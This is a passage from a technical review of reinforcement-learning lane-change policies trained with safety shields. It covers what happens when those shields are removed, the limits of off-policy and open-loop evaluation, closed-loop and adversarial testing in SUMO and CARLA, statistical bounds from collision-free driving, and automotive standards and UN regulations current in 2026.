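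Some agents were trained with a safety layer. For each manoeuvre, the layer plans a trajectory and computes every position surrounding vehicles could reach within their physical limits and the traffic rules. It permits the manoeuvre only if the car stays clear of these positions and could still brake safely afterwards. If no manoeuvre passes, a provably safe cruise control system takes over and keeps the car in its lane.

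In *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020), PPO agents drove along a curved road in CARLA with stationary pedestrians at random positions. The filter corrects only the steering and is meant to keep the car 4 m away from each pedestrian. Ferlez and colleagues made 200 test runs for each combination of training and testing conditions, then repeated the tests after shifting the pedestrians by a random distance. The table shows the share of test runs with a collision.

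| Test | Trained without, tested without | Trained with, tested without | Tested with, however trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, Krasowski and colleagues | about 1% | 23% to 27% | 0% |
| Pedestrians, Ferlez and colleagues | 8.5% | 44% | 0% |
| Shifted pedestrians, Ferlez and colleagues | 34% | 60% | 0% |

Both studies penalized collisions, but an agent that almost never collided could learn little from the penalty. The CARLA agent with the filter hit a pedestrian only three times during training. Krasowski and colleagues explain their result the same way, saying that agents trained with the layer could not handle dangerous situations because they had never experienced them.

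The obvious remedy is to penalize blocked actions. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by collecting its own apples first or by making the other snake crash. The shield (another name for a safety module) computes the probability of a collision over the next several moves and blocks any move whose risk is above a limit. A deep Q-learning agent trained for 270,000 steps with rewards that encouraged it to cut off its opponent. In two of the four versions, each blocked move carried a 100-point penalty, the same as losing the game. The table shows the number of wins in 1,000 games after training. All tests with a shield used a 1% risk limit.

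| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| 1% risk limit, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| 1% risk limit, penalty of 100 | 776 | 919 |
| 50% risk limit, penalty of 100 | 741 | 925 |

Agents trained with a shield won less often, and the penalty recovered fewer than half of the lost wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent learns less easily from a penalty for a move that might later lead to a crash than from the crash itself. Another likely reason is that the shielded agents never got into serious trouble, so they never practised getting out of it.

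The result was milder for a second agent, whose rewards favoured collecting apples over attacking. With the 1% limit, the penalty clearly reduced this agent's collisions after the shield was removed, though training without a shield still worked best. The difference suggests that penalties help less when a task rewards getting close to the limit, as overtaking in dense traffic does.

### Removing the module gradually

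In these three studies, learning had ended by the time the module was off. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, let their agents keep learning after the shield was off. The agents had tasks such as reaching a door while evading a robot, in six small grid worlds where they could see only part of their surroundings. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers removed the shield either all at once or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of safety violations for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks.

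| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Here, even sudden removal left the agent safer than if it had never had a shield, the opposite of the results from Snake and CARLA. This is partly because an untrained agent rarely reached the goal in these tasks without a shield. In one maze, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but with it survived long enough to reach the goal, after about 47 steps. The shielded agents therefore already knew a good route when the shield was removed, and they could learn from the crashes that followed.

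In *CBF-RL* (2025), Yang, Werner and colleagues trained a policy with a safety filter and then removed the filter on a real robot. Their method uses a barrier function, which is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of danger. During training in simulation, the filter corrects actions that would make the function fall too fast, and the reward includes a term based on the function. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. The reward term changes gradually as the agent approaches danger, which gives the agent more information than a fixed penalty of 100 for crossing a limit. The result shows that removal can work, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy has learned the whole safety rule.

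All five studies were online, but the harm from removing the module in the first three should also occur with a fixed log, though not at the same percentages. The harm comes from training on experience that a module has filtered, and the 2019 logs have the same gap. A conservative method such as CQL might reduce the harm, but none of these studies tested this. The closest offline evidence is that the policies Mirchevska and colleagues trained on data without failures crashed.

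The benefit of gradual removal does not carry over, because it depends on the experience the agent gains as the module fades out. A team with a simulator can add some of that experience to the log in advance by letting through a random share of the requests the module would normally block. If there were 10,000 such requests and one in ten were let through, the log would include about 1,000 dangerous lane changes and their outcomes.

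### The case for keeping the same module

The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it. This is a problem only if the filter is removed or changed. The optimality proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* supports keeping the filter, but it assumes a perfect filter, one that blocks an action exactly when it would take the system out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. The proof also assumes that the environment's dynamics don't change.

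SUMO's gap check is imperfect in this sense. It blocks some lane changes that would have gone well because the driver behind would have made room, and it allows others that would be dangerous in front of a human driver. The theorem is therefore a good reason to keep the module unchanged, but it does not guarantee the best possible safe policy.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares training with a safety filter to adding one after training. Two simulated four-legged robots played a game in which each tried to reach the other's end of the field first. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers trained a safety filter, put it into the simulator while the robots learned to play, and kept it on after training. They compared this with four methods that trained the robots without the filter, testing each method with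 and without the filter after training.

The policies that trained and played with the filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided a safety violation in 90.0%. Adding the filter after training raised the share of games without a violation from 65–84% to 84–92% for the other four methods, but they still won only 41% to 54% of their games. With one attacker and one defender, adding it after training lowered the win rate of the strongest of these methods from 68.1% to 46.0% without improving safety. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting their play.

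Results from two of the removal studies contradict this. In the highD experiment, agents that trained without the safety layer but drove with it reached their goal in 87% of scenarios, as often as the better of the two agents that had trained with it. In Snake, the deep Q-learning agent that had trained without a shield won 913 games when tested with one, about as many as the others. However, results for a simpler Q-learning agent in the same study support Wu and colleagues. When tested with the shield, this agent won 96 of 100 games if it had trained with the shield and 54 if it had not.

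The difference probably depends on how often the filter matters. The robots faced opponents who could exploit every interruption. The highD agents changed lanes only about once in five scenarios, so the filter had few chances to disrupt a plan. Motorway driving is usually more like the highD scenarios, but a car trying to overtake in heavy traffic is closer to the robots' situation.

A team with a simulator has good reason to train without the module, allowing crashes, and then drive with it. In the highD experiment, this did not reduce performance. If the safety layer had failed, the policy trained without it would have collided in about 1% of scenarios, compared with a quarter for the policy trained with it. Training without the layer took three million steps instead of one million, but training with it used 16 times as much computing time because the safety checks were slow. A team that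 has only a filtered log cannot train this way, and its best-supported option is to keep the same module.

### From a half-second rule to a 1.5-second rule

Suppose a policy is trained with the 0.5-second headway from the 2019 studies, and the manufacturer then installs a module that assumes 1.5 seconds, which is more realistic for human drivers. Our car is stuck at 18 m/s, and the left lane is moving at 24 m/s. SUMO's safe-gap calculation gives these distances in metres.

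| | 0.5 s rule | 1.5 s rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the car behind | 38.6 | 62.6 |
| Gap to the car ahead | 0 | 0.4 |
| Minimum gaps at both ends | 4 | 4 |
| Length of our car | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total space needed | 47.1 | 71.5 |

Almost all of the increase is the 24 m that the car behind covers in the additional second.

Suppose the spaces between cars in the left lane are evenly spread between 20 m and 100 m. The policy requests a lane change into every space that the old module would have accepted, just after a car has passed, when the gap behind is largest. If the other drivers do not adjust their speed, the old module accepts 66 of every 100 spaces and the new one accepts 36, so the new module rejects about 46% of the requests that used to succeed. The average wait for a usable space, counted from the moment a new space comes alongside, rises from about 3 seconds to about 15, which leaves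 the car about 70 m further back.

In denser traffic, where no space in the left lane is longer than 70 m, the new module blocks every request to move left. The policy's incorrect value estimates then become a bigger problem than the delay. Suppose the right lane is free and moving at 21 m/s. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving right is worth 8.6, and staying in the current lane at 18 m/s is worth 7.4. The policy still values a move into a 60 m space on the left at 9.74, because such moves succeeded in the log. It therefore keeps requesting that move instead of moving right, and the car stays at 18 m/s because the module blocks each request.

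Removing the refused request from the policy's options would not help, because the estimate for keeping the lane, 0.75 + 0.9 × 9.74 = 9.5, assumes that the car will move left two seconds later. Kalweit and colleagues found the same fault in safe policy extraction. The team can fix it the same way, by retraining on the old log with the 1.5-second rule in the learning target. The log is suitable because it contains plenty of lane changes that satisfy the stricter rule.

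Retraining alone is not enough if the new headway also applies to following. Behind a car doing 18 m/s, our car would settle at 27 m plus the minimum gap, where it used to settle at 9 m. In the old log, a car 27 m behind such a leader was usually still closing in, at up to 21.7 m/s. The log rarely contains a car that stays at that distance at 18 m/s, so the team needs new driving data for this situation.

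The opposite change, training with the 1.5-second rule and driving with the 0.5-second one, is more dangerous. The new module would allow moves into spaces of 47 m to 71 m, and the log contains no such moves. SUMO's quick drivers would cope with them, but human drivers might not.

Modules can also differ in less visible ways. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software tool for building shields. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property (often with a limit on how many steps ahead it applies), a risk threshold and a fallback action. Changing any of these affects which requested actions the shield rejects or what happens after a rejection.

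The choice of fallback alone can decide whether a policy finishes its task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) tests an agent that learned a route through a small grid world without a shield and then met obstacles placed across it. Without a shield, the agent crashed into them. When a shield replaced each unsafe move with a stop, the agent stayed in front of the obstacle forever. A shield that simulated the consequences of its own interventions one step further ahead got the agent to the goal in about 6% more steps than the shortest route. In a second test, with a gate that soon opened, stopping was the best response. SUMO's fallback of keeping the lane similarly works well when a gap is about to open and badly when the car needs another plan.

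A team that expects the module to change can prepare the policy for that. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes training an agent in many environments with the shield's current limits as part of its input. For lane changes, the team could record data with headways from 0.5 to 2 seconds and add the headway to the state. One policy could then output different actions under different rules, though only within the range of headways in the recorded data.

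Training a replacement module on the old log is less promising. *FAITH* learns its safety filter from stored experience and deliberately keeps old transitions that were unsafe or close to the boundary. A log recorded with SUMO's safety module active contains no unsafe transitions.

### Where the module itself can fail

The zero collision rates in the removal studies depend on modules whose assumptions were nearly correct. The safe-distance formula that Krasowski and colleagues used in their reward assumes that vehicles can brake at 11.5 m/s² and react within 0.32 seconds. For a car driving at 24 m/s behind one driving at 12 m/s, this gives a safe distance of 26.5 m. If a wet road limits both cars' braking to 6 m/s², the safe distance rises to 43.7 m. Krasowski and colleagues warn that setting the limits used in the prediction too low makes it unsafe, while setting them too high leaves the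 car hardly any room. They add that their agents already drove more cautiously than people in dense traffic. They recommend checking the limits by comparing the predictions with recorded behaviour.

Their count of zero also leaves out collisions that the agent did not cause, such as a recorded car running into it from behind. Recorded cars cannot brake for an agent that was not there when the drone filmed them, so the exclusion is reasonable. But it means the test gives little evidence of how real drivers would respond to the agent's lane changes.

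A module protects only against the hazards in its rule. The filter in CARLA steered the car away from pedestrians and had no rule about the edge of the road. By the end of training, the agent with the filter was hitting the curb in 30% of its runs, compared with 8% for the agent without it.

Some modules can also be too slow. The shield for Snake usually needed less than a second to compute 20 steps ahead, but in the worst case it needed about three seconds. Könighofer and colleagues recommend such a shield only where the agent can wait for the result. A car travelling at 24 m/s covers 72 m in three seconds. SUMO's gap check avoids this problem because it is a short formula, but its prediction is much simpler.

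On a real car, the module also depends on the accuracy of measured positions and speeds. In the example above, underestimating the speed of the car behind by 1 m/s shortens the required gap by almost 6 m. This hardly matters if the policy requests lane changes only into large gaps, but a policy that has learned to request one at every opportunity relies on the module to reject many dangerous requests. If the module wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous requests and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten such requests made within twenty seconds.

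A deliberate mismatch can reduce this pressure. The team can use the 1.5-second rule both in the policy's learning target and when the policy chooses an action, and keep the 0.5-second module as a backup. With the car behind doing 24 m/s, the policy stops requesting lane changes 24 m before the module's limit, so a 1 m/s speed error in the module alone makes no difference. The car overtakes less often, as in the example with the stricter module, but the policy was trained under this restriction and can plan around it. If both rules use the same faulty measurement, the larger margin still absorbs an error of 6 m.

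## Testing the learned policy outside the logged data

Whichever module a team chooses, the team still has to find out how the policy drives. The log alone is not enough for this, because it contains no collisions and leaves out many of the states that the policy's actions will lead to.

### Estimating results from the log

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. The best-known method, importance sampling, gives more weight to logged runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For N runs, the estimate is

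V ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢ Gᵢ, where wᵢ is the product of π(a | s) / β(a | s) over all steps of run i

Gᵢ is the discounted total reward of run i, π(a | s) is the probability that the learned policy takes the logged action, and β(a | s) is the probability that the data-collecting process took it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that evaluation is easier than learning because it needs data only along the path of the policy being tested, not that of the best policy.

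The formula fails in a made-up case where each run lasts one decision and starts beside a gap that SUMO's check rejects. The log records executed actions, so β is 1 for keeping the lane and 0 for moving left. The learned policy moves left 10% of the time. The ratio for that move is 0.1/0, which is undefined, but the program never computes it because no logged run contains the move. Every logged run keeps the lane and gets a weight of 0.9.

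If G is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, V estimates the collision probability. Every logged G is 0, so the estimate is 0, but the true probability is 10% if every move left would end in a crash. The formula gives an estimate of 0 for every policy when the log contains no collisions.

The weights should average 1, so their average of 0.9 here is a warning sign. The missing 0.1 is the probability that the policy does something the log doesn't contain. In longer runs, random variation in the weights easily hides such a shortfall.

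That variation is a problem even when the log contains every action. Suppose the collector chose among three actions with equal probability, and the learned policy always takes the same action in a given state. Each matching decision then multiplies the weight by 3, and one mismatch sets it to 0. Over five decisions, or ten seconds, an average of one stretch in 243 matches. The log has 100,000 separate stretches of that length, so about 412 contribute to the estimate. It has 50,000 stretches of ten decisions, and on average fewer than one of them contributes.

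The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how many runs really contribute to an estimate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a study outside the driving field, supports using it to judge in advance how risky the estimate is. According to the same study, a policy looks better than it is on the sample used to train it, so a team should set aside some complete runs before training.

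*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other estimators vary less but have more bias. One common estimator trains a new action-value function for the finished policy, with the target r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)). If the policy cuts in behind the truck, that target includes the network's extrapolated value for cutting in, as the original training target did. The evaluation can therefore repeat the learner's mistake and appear to confirm the policy.

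According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), no off-policy evaluation method was consistently reliable across tasks in the DOPE benchmark. The survey concludes that these methods can help choose among policies but cannot validate behaviour that the logged data doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues also considered off-policy evaluation too unreliable for driving and tested their policies only in simulation.

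The reward for the 2019 policies ignores crashes, so a narrow interval above the controller's value would not show that they are safe to deploy, although *PAC Guarantees* suggests that such an interval is a sign of safety. Importance sampling can still estimate how often the same safety module would block the policy over the next few seconds, if the log contains proposed actions that were chosen at random with known probabilities.

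### Predicting the log well and driving badly

An easier check is to run the policy on recorded scenes and measure how far its output is from what the driver did. Researchers call this open-loop testing because the policy's output has no effect on the next scene.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) shows how misleading a network's error on recorded driving can be. The study compared a network trained only on recorded driving with two that trained on their own driving in different simulators. On 1,500 held-out recordings, the network trained only on recorded driving had the lowest average path error, at 0.361 compared with 0.369 and 0.394, but it failed when it had to drive. The other two went into openpilot, a driver-assistance program, where the researchers followed 500 users for about two months.

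The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery. *LaWanle* (2026) adds that on nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, a model can score well by simply extrapolating its own motion. A lane-change policy could also score well by nearly always choosing "keep lane".

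### Closed-loop runs with the module on

The first closed-loop test should use the same safety module that the car will have, and should count the module's interventions as well as collisions. Counting interventions exposes a policy that depends on the module to reject its bad requests.

Suppose two policies each drive for 278 hours without a collision, earn the same return and request 50,000 lane changes. The safety module blocks 500 of the first policy's requests and 30,000 of the second's. If a sensor fault made the module accept one in 1,000 dangerous requests, the first policy would make about one dangerous lane change every 550 hours, and the second about one every nine hours.

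The share of blocked requests depends on traffic, so it needs a baseline, such as the share for a program that requests lane changes at random moments on the same road. If the module also blocks 60% of that program's requests, the second policy has learned nothing about gaps.

### Simulated runs with the module off

Turning off the gap check shows what the policy would do without it. In SUMO, this test requires lane-change mode 0, the default speed mode, and collision settings that count only physical contact as a collision and keep the crash in the log.

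This test exposes actions that the agent overrates and that never appear in the log. Collisions typically cluster within a few seconds of a lane change, at the combinations of gap and closing speed where the audit table had zeros. The count has to include cars that hit the agent from behind, which is the usual result of a bad cut-in. In the removal experiments on lane changing, about a quarter of the runs ended in a collision, so even a few hundred runs can reveal a serious problem.

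A low collision count may only mean that SUMO's simulated drivers reacted quickly and braked in time. SUMO can output surrogate safety measures, such as braking rates and the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). If the policy often cuts in 12 m ahead of a car that is closing at 6 m/s, the time to collision is two seconds, and the policy is relying on the other driver to prevent a collision that the safety module was meant to prevent.

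A team that plans to keep the safety module can use this test to see how much harm would follow if the module failed, and need not treat it as pass or fail.

### Changed traffic

Each of the following tests changes one thing about the traffic, so that the cause of a worse result is clear. The team should run each test with the safety module on and again with it off.

| Change | How to produce it | Defect it exposes | Typical result |
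|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | Force it to brake at its emergency rate | Lane changes that leave no reserve | Rear-end collisions shortly after a lane change |
| Drivers do not make room | Lane-change mode 768 and a low lcCooperative value | A policy that expects a request to open a gap | Many blocked requests and a car stuck behind slow traffic |
| Sensor noise | A separate gap check that uses the noisy measurements | Errors that the policy and the module share | Lane changes that a check with exact positions would have blocked |
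| New road layout | Ending lanes, slip roads, more or fewer lanes | States missing from the log | Weaving, or stopping at the end of a lane, often without a collision |

Test results with a hard-braking lead car depend heavily on the simulator's settings. Suppose our car has just changed lanes and is 14 m behind another car, with both travelling at 24 m/s. The lead car brakes at 9 m/s² and stops in 32 m, which leaves our car 46 m to stop. With a half-second delay before braking, our car needs 44 m if it also brakes at 9 m/s², but 76 m if it brakes at 4.5 m/s², so the same lane change leads to a crash only at the weaker braking setting.

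Slow reactions need a separate test because SUMO drivers who refuse to make room still brake in time. In SUMO, a driver can be set to react only every 1.5 seconds while the headway stays at half a second. The gap check uses the short headway, so it accepts lane changes that this driver reacts too slowly to handle. The same mismatch can also make some surrounding cars crash regardless of what the policy does. Repeating the runs with a car that never changes lanes gives a baseline number of collisions to subtract from the policy's results.

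Tests with sensor noise need to give the noisy values to both the policy and the safety check. SUMO's built-in check uses exact values, so the team has to write a second gap check that uses the noisy ones and let SUMO carry out any action that check allows.

A policy can also pass a scripted test without facing the conflict it was meant to create. For example, a script may make another car brake just as the policy's car is expected to move in behind it. If the policy stays in its lane, the braking doesn't affect it, but the run still counts as a success. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this closed-loop drift and addresses it with a program that monitors the traffic and changes the other cars' timing, routes and roles so that the planned conflict can still happen. In CARLA, this produced the intended conflicts more reliably than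 fixed scripts did. The program relies on hand-specified behaviour, but any team can adopt its scoring rule, which checks whether the conflict occurred before scoring how the policy drove.

### Starts close to a collision

Starting runs in near-collision states shows whether the policy can recover from dangers that the controller always avoided. SUMO normally checks that a vehicle is not inserted too close to another, but the user can disable these checks. The milder option `emergency-insert` allows insertion at a dangerous speed only if emergency braking can still prevent a crash.

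Some starting states lead to a collision whatever the car does, and a raw collision rate counts these against the policy. With three actions available at each of three decisions, there are only 27 possible sequences, so the team can simulate all of them from each starting state with the same traffic. For 1,000 starting states, this takes 27,000 six-second runs, or 45 hours of simulated driving. If at least one sequence avoids a collision in 700 of the starting states and the policy collides in 210 of those, its avoidable collision rate is 30%.

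Trying every sequence both with and without the gap check also tests the safety module, because in some states the only way to avoid a collision may be a lane change into a gap that the module rejects.

### Searching for failures

Random scenarios rarely include unusual combinations of gaps, speeds and braking times. If a policy fails in one of every 100,000 combinations, 10,000 random runs have less than a 10% chance of finding the failure. An adversary is a program that searches for failures by changing the scene and keeping the changes that bring the policy closer to a crash. It produces a list of failures to study, but the length of the list doesn't show how often they would occur on a road. The search also needs limits on what the other cars can do, or it will find ways to make them ram the agent.

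Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, used such a search to train a policy. Their program selects up to eight road users, changes their speed or when they appear, and can also change the car's starting state. The same policy drives through the original and altered scenes with identical random seeds. A threat score between 0 and 1 then compares the worst moments of the two runs, using time to collision, distance to other road users and the road edge, and any crashes. One altered cut-in raised the score by 0.11, while a change to a car-following scene lowered it by 0.05.

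The method also suits testing. Using identical random seeds separates the effect of the change from chance, and scoring the worst moments keeps a near miss from being lost among hours of uneventful driving.

In training, the policy took 2 million simulated miles to reach a level of collision avoidance that ordinary PPO reached after 4 million. Hu and colleagues then tested it on NAVSIM v2, a benchmark that approximates closed-loop driving with scenes prepared in advance. The policy scored 99.8% for avoiding at-fault collisions on the original scenes and 96.7% on harder synthetic ones, so its shortfall from a perfect score grew from 0.2 to 3.3 points. SimScale, the best earlier system on the harder scenes, dropped from 99.5% to 94.5%. A policy can therefore score almost perfectly on ordinary scenes and still fail much more often on altered ones, even after training on altered scenes.

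Hu and colleagues also report that random changes to the scenes helped much less than targeted ones, but the figures behind this are doubtful. Each of the three baselines in that comparison has exactly the same six scores as a different unrelated system in the paper's leaderboard table.

Unfamiliar scenes harm some policies more than others. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), two baselines, AD-MLP and Diffusion, did significantly worse in unseen scenes than in training scenes, while the pretrained end-to-end policies did about equally well in both. The simulator also registered some false collisions, so researchers should check individual crashes before trusting the collision count.

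Many benchmarks replay recorded traffic. In *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and do not react to the car under test. Replay is realistic only until the policy does something the original driver did not, and it cannot test cooperation with other vehicles.

None of these studies tested a policy trained on a rule-based controller's collision-free log. Hu and colleagues' policy could learn from its own simulated crashes, so a policy without that experience would probably have a larger drop in performance in the altered scenes.

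### What zero collisions proves

Suppose a test has n independent steps, each with the same collision probability p. The chance of seeing no collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero collisions in 500,000 independent steps (278 hours) gives an upper bound on the collision rate of about 3 in 500,000 steps, or one collision every 93 hours. At 24 m/s that is one every 8,000 km, so a policy that passes this test could still crash roughly twice a year for someone who drives 15,000 km a year. Establishing a bound of one collision per million kilometres would take 3 million kilometres without a collision, about 125 times as much driving.

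The bound covers only the combination of policy, module and traffic that produced the steps. The 2019 logs came from the random collector with SUMO's module in SUMO's traffic. A log without collisions therefore gives no bound for the policy trained on it. A test with the module on gives no bound for the policy without the module, and a test among SUMO's drivers gives none for traffic with human drivers.

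Steps in the same run are not independent, because they share the same drivers and a similar arrangement of cars. If the danger comes from particular mixtures of drivers, the number of independent runs matters more than the number of steps. The table shows three ways to divide 500,000 collision-free steps.

| Independent runs | Steps per run | 95% upper bound on the share of runs with a collision |
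|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 25.9% |
| 250 | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| 2,500 | 200 | 0.12% |

A policy that completes ten long runs on a ring road without crashing could still crash in a quarter of all driver mixtures. Many shorter runs, each with a new mixture of drivers, are better evidence, as long as each run lasts long enough for dangerous situations to develop.

The same calculation applies to scripted conflicts. If 1,000 runs end without a collision but the planned conflict occurred in only 50 of them, the upper bound on the collision rate in that conflict is 5.8%, not the 0.3% obtained by counting all 1,000 runs.

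Testing several versions of a policy also weakens the evidence. A policy that crashes in 0.5% of scenarios has a 27% chance of completing 260 scenarios without a collision. If a team tests five equally unsafe versions, each on 260 fresh scenarios, the chance that at least one has no collisions is about 80%. The team should choose a version using one set of scenarios and calculate the bound on its crash rate from another.

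### Standards and rules in December 2026

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, because a system's specification or performance is inadequate. A policy that cuts in because its log lacked small gaps is an example. The standard divides scenarios into four areas according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Much of the testing it describes aims to find unknown hazardous scenarios, as do the log audit and the adversarial search. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO is preparing a second, which was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

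ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives more specific guidance on data. It sets out a life cycle for datasets that covers safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. For a driving log, the safety analysis is the natural place to record which actions the safety module removed. The chapter on safety requirements has a separate part for supervised learning, where a model learns from correct answers, but none for reinforcement learning. ISO states in the introduction that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible because the uses vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Each project therefore has to build its own argument that the system is safe. The document is in use but due for revision, and ISO registered a proposal in March 2026 for a new part with general requirements (ISO,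 2026).

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), centres on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It covers machine learning and the data it uses, but sets no pass/fail criteria for safety.

In June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle forum approved two texts on automated driving. Both require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation, No. 185, binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU. The Global Technical Regulation, No. 26, is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

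Neither text was directly binding in December 2026. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to the UN Regulation. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts require an audited safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after sale, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Both apply to systems that take over the whole driving task, at least in some conditions, so a lane-change policy in an ordinary driver-assistance system would be outside their scope.

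The summaries by Inside Global Tech, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) list no separate requirement for training data, so a manufacturer would probably have to address gaps in a log as part of the safety case. The requirements for simulation are more specific. Manufacturers must show that their virtual tests are credible, and a June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of every simulation tool. For SUMO, those limits would include simulated drivers who react within half a second and make room on request.

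A UN working group is drafting a reference document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, which it plans to submit in June 2027. A draft summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained system as a new version that needs validation again. If a team repairs its log and retrains the policy, the old version's collision-free hours do not count towards a bound on the new version's collision rate.
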